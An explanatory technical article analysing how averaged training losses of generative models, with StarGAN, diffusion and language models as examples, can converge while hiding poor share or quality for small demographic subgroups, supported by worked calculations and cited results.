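# What loss curves reveal and conceal about generative models: converged training losses and persistent subgroup bias

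## What do training losses measure, and what is a subgroup failure?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. Each step changes the parameters to lower the *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some task. A *loss curve* plots the loss against the number of steps. It typically falls steeply, then slowly, and eventually levels off, at which point the loss has *converged*.

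Such a loss is almost always an average over the training data. In the classical approach, as Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, describe it, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(x^{(i)})$$

where $m$ is the number of examples and $P_\theta(x^{(i)})$ is the probability density that the model assigns to example $i$. The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Every example has the weight $1/m$, and the total holds no record of which examples raised it. A flat curve therefore shows that an average has stopped changing, and little more. The model may still be getting better on common examples and worse on rare ones, with the two movements cancelling. Or it may have stalled everywhere, well short of the best loss it could reach.

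A *subgroup* is any part of the data that shares an attribute, such as a skin tone, a dialect or a disease, whether or not anyone has labelled it. A model of faces might omit a small subgroup, distort its features or render it less sharply than the rest, and the model's aggregate loss, the average over all the data, might still settle at an acceptable value.

### Generative adversarial networks

Most of the evidence on this problem in images comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The *generator* $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples. The *discriminator* $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side's progress forcing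 the other to improve. In symbols, the two networks play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The expression is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training alternates between steps that change the discriminator to raise it and steps that change the generator to lower it.

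Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator returns 1/2 for every sample because it cannot tell real from generated. If training reliably reached that point, the only subgroup problems would be those already in the data. But the proof of convergence assumes that each player can update its function directly, whereas real training updates a network's parameters. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof does not apply in that case because it depends on convexity.

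### The StarGAN objective

The running example here is StarGAN (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a GAN built for image-to-image translation. It takes a photograph of a face and a requested label, such as blond hair, and returns the same face altered to match. Earlier systems needed a separate generator for every ordered pair of categories, so four categories required twelve generators. StarGAN uses one generator for all of them. Choi and colleagues trained it on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, and held back 2,000 of the images for testing.

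Here $x$ is a photograph, $c'$ its own labels, $c$ the requested labels, and $y = G(x,c)$ the edited image. The discriminator outputs $S$, a score for whether an image is real, and $H$, the probabilities for its labels. This setup gives three kinds of loss.

The *adversarial loss* rewards realism. Choi and colleagues first write it in Goodfellow's logarithmic form and then, for stability and image quality, replace it with a version from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed:

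$$A = \mathbb{E}[S(x)] - \mathbb{E}[S(y)] - 10\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla S(\hat{x})\rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

Here $S$ is now an unbounded score rather than a probability. The first two terms measure the gap between the average scores of real and edited images. The last term is a *gradient penalty*, which keeps the slope of the score close to 1 at points $\hat{x}$ between real and edited images. Without it, the discriminator could widen the gap simply by scaling up all its scores.

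The *classification loss* rewards the requested change, and it comes in two halves:

$$C_{\text{real}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log H(c' \mid x)], \qquad C_{\text{edit}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log H(c \mid y)]$$

The half for real images, $C_{\text{real}}$, trains the discriminator to recognise hair colour, gender and age from the labels in the data. The half for edited images, $C_{\text{edit}}$, penalises the generator when the discriminator does not assign the requested label to the edited image.

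Neither of these losses prevents the generator from returning a realistic blond stranger. The *reconstruction loss* is there to keep the rest of the picture in place:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - G(y,c')\rVert_1$$

The generator edits the photograph, then edits the result back to the original labels, and pays for every difference between the outcome and the photograph it started from. The two networks minimise the weighted sums

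$$\text{discriminator: } -A + C_{\text{real}}, \qquad \text{generator: } A + C_{\text{edit}} + 10R$$

so the reconstruction loss carries ten times the weight of the other two.

The released StarGAN code uses the Wasserstein version of the adversarial loss, as shown by the lines reproduced in *starGAN* (2018), a Chinese-language walkthrough by the blogger tjjtjjtjj. The discriminator's loss is the mean score of edited images minus the mean score of real ones, plus the penalty. The generator's adversarial loss is the mean score of its own images with the sign reversed. The blogger was puzzled that the code takes a bare mean where earlier GANs had used "true" and "false". With this loss, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the discriminator's loss but shifts the generator's, so the generator's adversarial curve can drift up or down even when the images stay the same.

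The code logs seven losses, four for the discriminator and three for the generator, and each is a mean over a batch of 16 photographs. The reconstruction loss is also averaged over pixels, and the realism score over patches, because the discriminator scores regions of the image separately. For CelebA, the classification loss adds up the errors on all the labels, so no single label, such as hair colour, has its own curve. The requested labels come from shuffling the labels of the photographs in the batch. A label that is rare in the data is therefore also rare among the requests, and edits towards it contribute correspondingly little to the loss.

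StarGAN's training schedule is another reason to be cautious about flat loss curves. Choi and colleagues held the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, constant for ten passes through CelebA and then reduced it steadily to zero over the next ten. By the end the parameters hardly change, so the curves would level off whatever the quality of the images.

### Group share and group quality

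A generative model can fail a subgroup in two ways that have little to do with each other. It can produce the subgroup too rarely, or it can produce it badly. A little notation makes the distinction exact. Suppose the data divide into groups, where group $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training data and its real members have the distribution $p_k$. Let $\rho_k$ be the group's fraction among generated samples and $q_k$ the distribution of those samples. Then

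$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(x), \qquad p_{\text{model}}(x) = \sum_k \rho_k\, q_k(x)$$

*Group share* concerns the weights $\pi_k$ and $\rho_k$. *Group quality* concerns how well $q_k$ matches $p_k$, in both variety and sharpness. A model might generate elderly faces in the right proportion but blur all of them, or generate them very well but only once in ten thousand samples.

Users of an editing model such as StarGAN supply the photographs, so each group's share of the output depends mostly on its share of the input. The shares can still go wrong if the edits move people from one group to another. In *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision*, Deviyani (2022) trained StarGAN on a different face collection, UTKFace, with ethnicity among the labels, and mentions that requesting a female face can also change the ethnic group of the person shown. Deviyani counted this as an advantage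 because the goal was to add varied images to a training set, but it would be a failure for someone editing their own portrait.

### Copied and amplified bias

Whether a group's share of a model's output is wrong depends on what it is compared with. In their survey *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Chakraborty, Reddy K S and colleagues (2023) note that GANs have shown gender and racial biases, "potentially reflecting" those in the training data. That wording leaves open whether a GAN only reproduces an imbalance in the data or makes it worse.

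CelebA illustrates the difference. Khan and Mahmoud (2018), in *Considering Race a Problem of Transfer Learning*, sorted its images by race with a classifier and manual checks, and counted 140,638 images of white people and 56,375 of everyone else. The second group makes up 28.6 per cent of the images, and perhaps somewhat less, because Khan and Mahmoud put contentious cases in it. A generator trained on these images to produce faces from random numbers has *copied* the imbalance of its data if about 29 per cent of its faces are non-white. If only 15 per cent are, it has *amplified* the imbalance, meaning that $\rho_k$ has fallen below $\pi_k$.

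At the ideal end point of Goodfellow's game, the generator matches the data, skew included, so copying an imbalance is not an error by the standard of the loss. It is an error only by comparison with something outside the training set, such as the population that will use the model, so better optimisation would not remove it. Amplifying an imbalance is a departure from the data, which a perfectly minimised adversarial loss would exclude. When amplification occurs, either training stopped short of that minimum or the loss was insensitive to the difference.

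### Mode collapse

The best-known way a GAN fails to match its training data is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of sample found in that data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator, it starts to map many different random inputs to the same output and produces only what the discriminator currently scores highest.

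*GAN Training Pitfalls* (Fuge, 2025) gives a small example in which the losses differ little between runs whose samples differ greatly in diversity. The GAN uses the logarithmic loss, and its data are points in the plane, clustered in a ring. In one run, Fuge set the discriminator's learning rate to a tenth of the generator's. After 120 passes through the data, the discriminator's loss was 1.370 and the generator's was 0.731. In another run, the discriminator learned faster than the generator, under a constraint that kept its output from changing abruptly, and the losses after 120 passes were 1.376 and 0.699. Both pairs are close to 1.386 and 0.693, the losses for a discriminator that always answers 1/2. But the diversity score was 0.34 in the first run and 4.66 in the second. Within the first run, the diversity score rose from 0.015 to 0.650 between the 40th and 80th passes, while the discriminator's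 loss moved only from 1.346 to 1.368. These are single runs on a toy problem, and StarGAN's Wasserstein loss behaves differently, but they show that steady losses do not guarantee varied samples.

Mode collapse and subgroup failure overlap but are not the same. Collapse can remove a subgroup altogether, which is a failure of share, or leave it at its proper share but repeat the same few faces, which is a failure of quality. A model can also render a subgroup poorly without any collapse. Lack of variety can also come from a model's design rather than from collapse. StarGAN, for example, learns a deterministic mapping for each category, according to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), so a given photograph has exactly one blond version. StarGAN v2 changed this by replacing the labels with codes for different styles within a category.

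### Groups without labels

StarGAN's losses refer to people only through the labels that its users choose. The default training command on the project's public page, *Official PyTorch Implementation of StarGAN*, by yunjey, lists five: black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male and young. Race could not be among them because CelebA has no label for it. The closest of its 40 attributes is "pale skin". Khan and Mahmoud had to produce their own annotation before they could count the groups. According to Deviyani, such gaps result from the cost of collecting sensitive attributes and from privacy concerns.

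The classification loss measures whether a face has acquired the requested hair colour, but no term measures whether the person's apparent race has stayed the same. The reconstruction loss may penalise a change of race indirectly, but it compares images pixel by pixel and averages the result over all faces. Human evaluation does not necessarily reveal the problem either. To evaluate StarGAN, Choi and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between the outputs of four methods, and StarGAN received 66.2 per cent of the votes for changes of hair colour. But they reported the votes by the attribute that the model changed, not by the group of the person in the photograph, so these results are also averages across groups.

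### Why GANs, when most image generators are now diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have since displaced GANs in most image generation. But GANs remain the clearest case for studying what a converged loss can miss, because an objective like StarGAN's has separate terms for realism, the requested label and fidelity to the input. We can therefore examine how a subgroup failure would affect each term.

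GAN losses are also the hardest to interpret. Diffusion models and language models train against targets that the data fix in advance, so a lower loss on the same data means a better fit on average. A GAN's adversarial loss depends on a discriminator that changes throughout training, so very different generators can have the same loss. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein loss partly to fix this, and reported that its curve tracks the visible quality of the samples. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) disputes the explanation that the loss works by approximating that distance. It reports that in GANs that produce good images, the version with a gradient penalty, which StarGAN uses, approximates the distance poorly.

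## How far can a failing subgroup move an average loss?

An average over all the data is also an average over groups. Suppose that every training example belongs to exactly one group, and let $L_k(\theta)$ be the *per-group loss*, the loss averaged over the members of group $k$ alone. The aggregate loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k\, L_k(\theta)$$

where $\pi_k$ is again the group's share of the training data. A group can move the aggregate loss only by its share times the change in its own loss. If the loss of a 2 per cent group rises by 0.5, the average rises by 0.01, and an improvement of about 0.01 in everyone else's loss is enough to cancel it.

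The formula applies directly to StarGAN's classification and reconstruction losses, which are plain averages over photographs. It also applies to the adversarial loss, but only at a given moment, because the discriminator keeps changing.

### A 2 per cent group that never improves

Suppose that every group starts with a loss of 1.00. During training, the loss of 98 per cent of the data falls to 0.30, while the remaining 2 per cent stay at 1.00. The average ends at

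$$0.98 \times 0.30 + 0.02 \times 1.00 = 0.314$$

If the small group had improved as much as the rest, the average loss would have been 0.300, so the average fell 98 per cent as far as it would have in a fully successful run. The average would also have been 0.314 if every group had reached 0.314, or if the small group had reached zero while the rest stopped at 0.320.

Training software usually plots the loss of single batches, which makes the difference even harder to see. If StarGAN's batches of 16 are random, each has a $0.98^{16}$, or about 72 per cent, chance of containing nobody from the 2 per cent group. Those batches have an average loss of 0.300, the same as if the group had no problem. About 24 per cent of batches contain one member and average 0.344. But losses also vary between photographs for reasons unrelated to the group. If the losses of individual photographs have a standard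 deviation of 0.2, batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.05, more than three times the 0.014 difference.

Averaging the loss over one pass through CelebA, about 12,500 batches, would smooth out this noise and bring the standard error below 0.0005. The smoothed curve would visibly settle at 0.314 rather than 0.300, but a reader couldn't tell from it that 0.300 had been attainable.

### The missing reference level

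One can recognise 0.314 as a failure only by knowing the lowest loss that any model could reach on the same data. The *excess loss* is the actual loss minus this floor. Without the floor, even the per-group losses are ambiguous. The small group's photographs may be so noisy that no model could get below 1.00 on them, in which case 0.314 is the best possible result. Alternatively, a better model might have brought the majority to 0.20, in which case this model serves everyone badly.

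In diffusion models the floor is above zero and usually unknown, as Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, explain. A diffusion model learns to recover an image from a version with noise added. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best possible prediction is their average, and some error always remains. For a model that predicts the clean image $x_0$ from its noisy version $x_t$, the lowest attainable loss at noise level $t$ is

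$$J_t^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t}\left[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)\right]$$

which is the variance of the clean images that fit a given noisy one, averaged over noisy images. It is close to zero when there is little noise and approaches the variance of the whole dataset when there is a lot. After a loss has converged, Xu and colleagues point out, one still doesn't know whether the model is close to this optimum or could improve with further tuning. They developed ways to estimate the floor from the data. Since the floor is a variance, a subgroup with more varied images will tend to have a higher one, so two groups with equal losses need not be equally well modelled.

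Language models have the same difficulty. Their usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the exact identity

$$L = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y \mid X} \,\|\, Q_{Y \mid X})\right]$$

Here $X$ is the preceding text, $Y$ is what follows it, $P$ is the true probabilities and $Q$ is the model's. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model's loss can fall below it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss due to the model's errors, but training logs show only the sum of the two.

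Estimates of the floor for text are imprecise. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a working value of 0.593 bits per byte. The best loss in its comparison is 0.638, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base. The analysis tries both numbers as the floor, and they differ by about 7 per cent. In the example above, complete failure on the small group raised the average by less than 5 per cent, so an increase of that relative size would fall within the uncertainty about the floor.

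### Why a small group can stay behind

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Differentiating the weighted sum gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \nabla L_k(\theta)$$

so the share that limits a group's effect on the curve also limits its pull on the parameters. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a deliberately simple problem. Each group has a parameter $w_k$ of its own and the loss $w_k^2/2$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$,

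$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With a step size of 1, the parameter for a 98 per cent group gets within 1 per cent of its target in two steps, while the parameter for a 2 per cent group needs 228. Much larger steps would make the large group's parameter unstable.

Kunstner and colleagues note that slow progress on 1 per cent of the data need not affect the average loss much, but slow progress on many small groups does. They altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that half the images belonged to ten large classes and half to about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the second half, and the average loss stalled. The average conceals failure on a rare group if the model does well on most of the data, which it can't do when it fails on rare groups that together make up the majority.

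StarGAN and most other modern generators use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In the simple problem, where the groups have separate parameters, this rescaling makes the group's share almost irrelevant. Adam also made progress on both halves in the MNIST experiment. But when groups share parameters, Adam receives only the weighted sum of their gradients and cannot restore the small group's part of it. Adam does not always close the gap in practice. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a knowledge task with very unequal numbers of examples per class, in which Adam remained worse on the rare classes, while a newer optimiser, Muon, had learned them almost completely after 5,000 steps.

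A group's small share of the data can affect the final result as well as the speed of learning, depending on whether the groups conflict. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear model in which each class occupies its own direction in the data. Gradient descent learns the large classes first, whereas an idealised version of Muon learns all of them at the same rate. Both reach the same solution, so the small classes catch up under gradient descent with enough training.

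When groups want different values of the same parameter, it doesn't. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give an example with a single parameter $x$, for which the majority's best value is 0 and the minority's is $c$. With shares of 98 and 2 per cent, the aggregate loss is

$$L(x) = 0.98\,\frac{x^2}{2} + 0.02\,\frac{(x-c)^2}{2}$$

and its minimum is at $x = 0.02c$. The minority's loss there is 96 per cent of what it would be if the model had ignored the group completely. Training has fully converged, and further steps would change nothing.

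The flat curve is misleading because the small group can still have a large gradient at that point. At any minimum, the groups' weighted gradients sum to zero, and *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) uses this condition to show that the smaller of two groups has the larger gradient. With shares of 98 and 2 per cent, the small group's gradient is 49 times as large as the majority's. A small change to the parameters could still reduce the small group's loss considerably, but it would raise the majority's loss enough to increase the average slightly.

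Neural networks can also stay near such a majority solution for a long time before leaving it. Bachoc and colleagues proved that when the minority contributes little to the loss, each stationary point of the aggregate loss lies close to a stationary point of the majority's loss. They then trained an image classifier on the majority and continued with a dataset that included a minority of about 3 per cent. Reaching the nearby solution for the full data took 469 passes on average, although the parameters changed by only 0.6 per cent. In a separate comparison, one run stopped when overall accuracy passed 99 per cent, after 100 passes, and still had a high minority loss. Another continued until minority accuracy passed 99 per cent, which took 140 passes. Preliminary runs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, showed the same delay. All of these models were classifiers, so the numbers may not apply to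 generators, but the weighted sum that causes the delay is the same for both.

### A group that appears too rarely

The examples so far concern quality. Group share can be treated in the same way for models that train on likelihood, meaning the probability they assign to real data. For a sample $x$ in group $k$, the ratio of the data's density to the model's is $\pi_k p_k(x) / \rho_k q_k(x)$, where $\rho_k$ is again the group's share of the output, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ describe its real and generated members. Taking logarithms and averaging over the data splits the excess loss into two parts:

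$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{\rho_k}}_{\text{wrong shares}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q_k)}_{\text{poor quality}}$$

Now suppose that a group makes up 2 per cent of the data but only 0.2 per cent of the model's output, and that the model is perfect in every other respect. The excess loss is

$$0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.002} + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.998} \approx 0.046 - 0.018 = 0.028$$

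nats per sample, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The loss grows slowly as the group gets rarer. At one generated sample in 50 million it is still only 0.26 nats, and it becomes infinite only if the model gives the group no probability at all.

These amounts are tiny compared with the loss of a whole document. At Kimi-K2-Base's 0.638 bits per byte, a 4,000-byte document has a total loss of about 1,770 nats. Producing the group at a tenth of its true rate would add less than 0.002 per cent to that total, which changes the loss per byte only in the fifth decimal place.

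*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme example for images. It mixes a good model with noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are meaningless. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so its loss rises by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. The losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, even on photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. A rise of 4.61 nats is small next to such differences, so a shortfall of 0.028 nats in one group is unlikely to be noticed.

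The increase in average loss would still be measurable if the flawed model could be compared with a second model, identical except that it produces the group at the correct 2 per cent. The flawed model's loss would be 2.30 nats higher than the second model's on each document from the group and 0.018 nats lower on every other document. Over 10,000 documents, the average difference would be 0.028 nats, with a standard error of about 0.003, so it would be easy to detect. But nobody has the second model. It is easier to count the group's members in generated samples, provided that one can recognise them. Ten thousand samples should contain about 200, but the flawed model would produce about 20.

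### The same total with different groups inside

Even exact group shares and a known excess loss do not settle how well a model renders each group. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove this for *f-divergences*, a family of measures of the mismatch between two distributions. The family includes the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to which the original GAN loss is related. Write $d$ for the divergence between the data and the model, and $d_k$ for the divergence between the real and generated members of group $k$. If the model reproduces the group shares exactly, then

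$$d = \sum_k \pi_k\, d_k$$

The paper's Theorem 3.1 concerns data in which all $m$ groups have the same share. For any overall divergence $\varepsilon$ above zero and below the maximum, and any gap $\gamma$ between zero and $\varepsilon$, there is a model with overall divergence $\varepsilon$ and exactly the right group shares in which one group's divergence exceeds every other group's by at least $\gamma$. In the proof's construction, that group has a divergence of $\varepsilon + \gamma(m-1)/m$ and each of the others has $\varepsilon - \gamma/m$, so the average is $\varepsilon$.

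The construction also requires the unlucky group's divergence to be below the maximum, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, on a scale that ends at 2, two groups with $\varepsilon = 1.9$ and $\gamma = 1.8$ would require a divergence of 2.8. The condition makes no difference for the small values of $\varepsilon$ hoped for after training.

Vérine and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Half of the points come from a bell curve centred at −0.5 and cut off at zero, and the other half come from its mirror image centred at 0.5. The model is a single bell curve, rescaled on each side of zero so that each group gets exactly half of the samples. Several such models have an overall Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1. In one, the two groups have almost equal divergences, but in two others, one group has a divergence of 0.02 and the other has 1.98.

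That gap exceeds the overall divergence, so it is larger than the theorem guarantees, but two equal groups that average 1 can be almost 2 apart. The example also involves a poor model, since a total of 1 is halfway up a scale that evidently ends at 2. If the total were 0.05, the worse of two equal groups could have a divergence of at most 0.10. Vérine and colleagues describe the model as "performing arbitrarily worse" on one group, which is too strong for a fixed total.

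They also built a version with faces. From the output of a diffusion model they made two sets of images, each with the correct proportions of men and women. In one set they added mild noise and some duplicates to both sexes. In the other they left the women alone but added strong noise and many duplicates to the men. Overall *recall*, an estimate of how much of the real data the generated images cover, was almost the same, at 60.0 and 60.3 per cent. In the set with even damage, recall was 48 per cent for men and 45 for women. In the other set it was 1.5 per cent for men and 91 for women. (Estimated recall is not additive, so the group figures need not average to the total.)

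The theorem and both illustrations show that such models exist, not that training tends to find them, though Vérine and colleagues also measured gaps between groups in trained models. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single distance cannot distinguish excellent samples of the majority from coverage of the whole population. The result from Vérine and colleagues makes this warning precise, though the warning applies only to distances above zero.

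### What a small total does guarantee

A divergence is never negative, so no group's contribution can exceed the total. From $\pi_k d_k \le d$ it follows that

$$d_k \le \frac{d}{\pi_k}$$

If the overall divergence is exactly zero, every group's divergence is zero and the model renders them all correctly. If it is small, the limit on each group's divergence depends on the group's size. With a total of 0.01, the divergence of a 98 per cent group is at most about 0.0102, while that of a 2 per cent group can be as high as 0.5. A group reaches its limit when the model renders everyone else perfectly. For a group of one person in a thousand, the calculated limit is 10, which rules nothing out because divergence cannot exceed 2.

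For the KL divergence, the bound holds even if the model gets the groups' shares wrong, because the term for wrong shares is also never negative. That term alone implies that a likelihood model with an excess loss below 0.028 nats per sample must produce a 2 per cent group at more than a tenth of its proper rate.

The same step works for any loss that cannot be negative, but it gives only a weak bound when applied to the raw loss. An average loss of 0.314 allows a 2 per cent group to have a loss of up to 15.7. The useful bounds apply to the excess loss, so calculating them requires knowing the floor. For the 4,000-byte document, the two candidate floors of 0.593 and 0.638 bits per byte are about 120 nats apart. To rule out the tenfold shortfall in group share, we would need to know the floor more than 4,000 times as precisely.

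## What does a flat adversarial loss say about the generator?

A likelihood model has an infinite loss if it gives a group zero probability, but a GAN has no such safeguard because its generator never assigns probabilities to real images. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for its own samples, so the penalty for leaving out a group depends on what the discriminator can detect. One can calculate that penalty exactly for a discriminator with unlimited capacity and training time.

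### The ideal discriminator

Take the logarithmic loss and hold the generator fixed. The discriminator's loss is

$$\ell(D) = -\int \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\right] dx$$

An unlimited discriminator can choose its output separately for every image $x$. Write $a$ for the data's density at $x$, $b$ for the model's, and $t$ for the output. The best $t$ maximises $a\log t + b\log(1-t)$, and setting the derivative $a/t - b/(1-t)$ to zero gives $t = a/(a+b)$. The ideal discriminator is therefore

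$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

This is the probability that $x$ is real if real and generated images are equally common. To find the resulting loss, let $m$ be the half-and-half mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1 - D^* = p_{\text{model}}/2m$, and substitution gives

$$\ell(D^*) = 2\ln 2 - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,m) = 1.386 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$$

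where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, for distributions that don't overlap. (The example from Vérine and colleagues used a scale that ended at 2.) A discriminator's loss falls as the generator gets worse, so the sign of trouble is a value *below* 1.386.

### The cost of losing a 5 per cent group

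Suppose that a group makes up 5 per cent of the data, that the generator never produces it, and that the generator renders everyone else perfectly. The ideal discriminator returns 1 for members of the group, since only real images show them. For everyone else it returns $0.95/1.95$, or 0.487, because their images are slightly more common among the generated ones. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\left[0.05\ln 2 + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.975} + \ln\frac{1}{0.975}\right] \approx 0.018 \text{ nats}$$

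and the discriminator's loss falls from 1.386 to 1.351. For small groups the fall is about 0.69 times the group's share, so it shrinks in proportion to the group.

| Generator, otherwise perfect | JS divergence (nats) | Ideal discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 0 | 1.386 |
| Produces a 5 per cent group at half its share | 0.002 | 1.382 |
| Never produces a 2 per cent group | 0.007 | 1.372 |
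| Never produces a 5 per cent group | 0.018 | 1.351 |
| Produces only one of ten equal classes | 0.526 | 0.335 |

Bias amplification that halves a group's share lowers the loss by only 0.004. Wholesale collapse, in the last row, lowers it far more. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a generator that produces only the digit 8, and explains that training stalls because the discriminator returns 0.5 for these images. This can happen if the discriminator has learned what an 8 looks like but not how often one occurs. An ideal discriminator would return 1/11, since an 8 would be ten times as likely to come from the generator as from the data, and its loss would be far below 1.386.

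Even the ideal discriminator gives the generator little help in recovering a missing group. The generator's gradient depends on how the discriminator's output changes around the generator's own samples, and in the 5 per cent example that output is 0.487 for all of them. The discriminator returns 1 for the missing faces, but this doesn't affect the gradient because the generator never produces such faces. A real discriminator's output varies more smoothly between images, and *Generative Models* recommends smoothing it further to strengthen the gradients, but whether those gradients point towards the missing group depends on the network.

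### Why real discriminators detect less

The table gives the losses of an ideal discriminator, which are the lowest possible against each generator. A discriminator that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1.386 whatever the generator does, so a loss near 1.386 can mean that the images match the data or that the discriminator is weak. Fuge's run with the slowed discriminator ended with a loss of 1.370. For an ideal discriminator, that would correspond to a generator that omits a group of about 2 per cent, but the diversity score was less than a tenth of the other run's.

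Random variation between batches also hides small omissions. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the real images, 44 per cent of batches of 16 real images will contain nobody from it. In the example above, variation in the number of group members per batch is enough on its own to give the ideal discriminator's batch loss a standard deviation of 0.039, while omitting the group lowers the average loss by only 0.035. Averaging over many batches would remove the noise, but both networks change over those batches.

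The table also assumes that the generator reproduces everyone else perfectly. Photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of possible images, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that a generator's output is unlikely to overlap with it much. Without overlap, the divergence is 0.693 and the ideal loss is zero, whether or not the generator leaves out a group. Ordinary GAN losses stay away from zero largely because real discriminators are not ideal.

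Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what a discriminator of limited size can measure. They replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *neural net distance*

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\right|$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of discriminators with $p$ parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. This is the largest difference in average score that any such discriminator can produce between two distributions. They also define a version for the logarithmic loss.

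Suppose a generator produces only $m$ fixed images, drawn at random from the true distribution. Arora and colleagues proved that if $m$ is at least of the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, then with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$ the neural net distance between this generator and the truth is at most $\varepsilon$. For any single discriminator, the average score over $m$ random images is close to the true average, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially in $p$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ is somewhat larger than $p$, the averages are close for all discriminators at once, so none can separate the two distributions by more than $\varepsilon$. More training images would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

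The usual distances give very different results for the same pair of distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a bell curve in many dimensions and any finite sample from it is $\ln 2$, its maximum. Arora and colleagues also suggest that if the human visual system behaves like a network of moderate size, samples would look realistic to people whenever the neural net distance is small, even if the generator has not learned the distribution. Inspecting samples, like checking the loss, could then miss this failure.

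The theorem is less damaging for large networks than it might seem. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number of images is on the order of 100 million, about 500 times the size of CelebA. The images are also random draws from the true distribution, so a group that makes up 5 per cent of that distribution would appear in about 5 per cent of them. The theorem is about limited variety and doesn't show that groups go missing.

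A separate calculation from the same definition covers missing groups. If the generator omits a group with share $\pi$ and is otherwise perfect, then

$$d_{\mathcal F} = \pi \,\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{group}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[D]\,\right| \le \pi$$

If the generator omits a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data, no discriminator, however large, can measure a distance above 0.05. The distance reaches 0.05 only if the discriminator scores every member of the group at one end of the scale and everyone else at the other. If the group's average score differs from the rest by only 0.2, the distance is 0.01.

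### Why the shape of the curve is ambiguous

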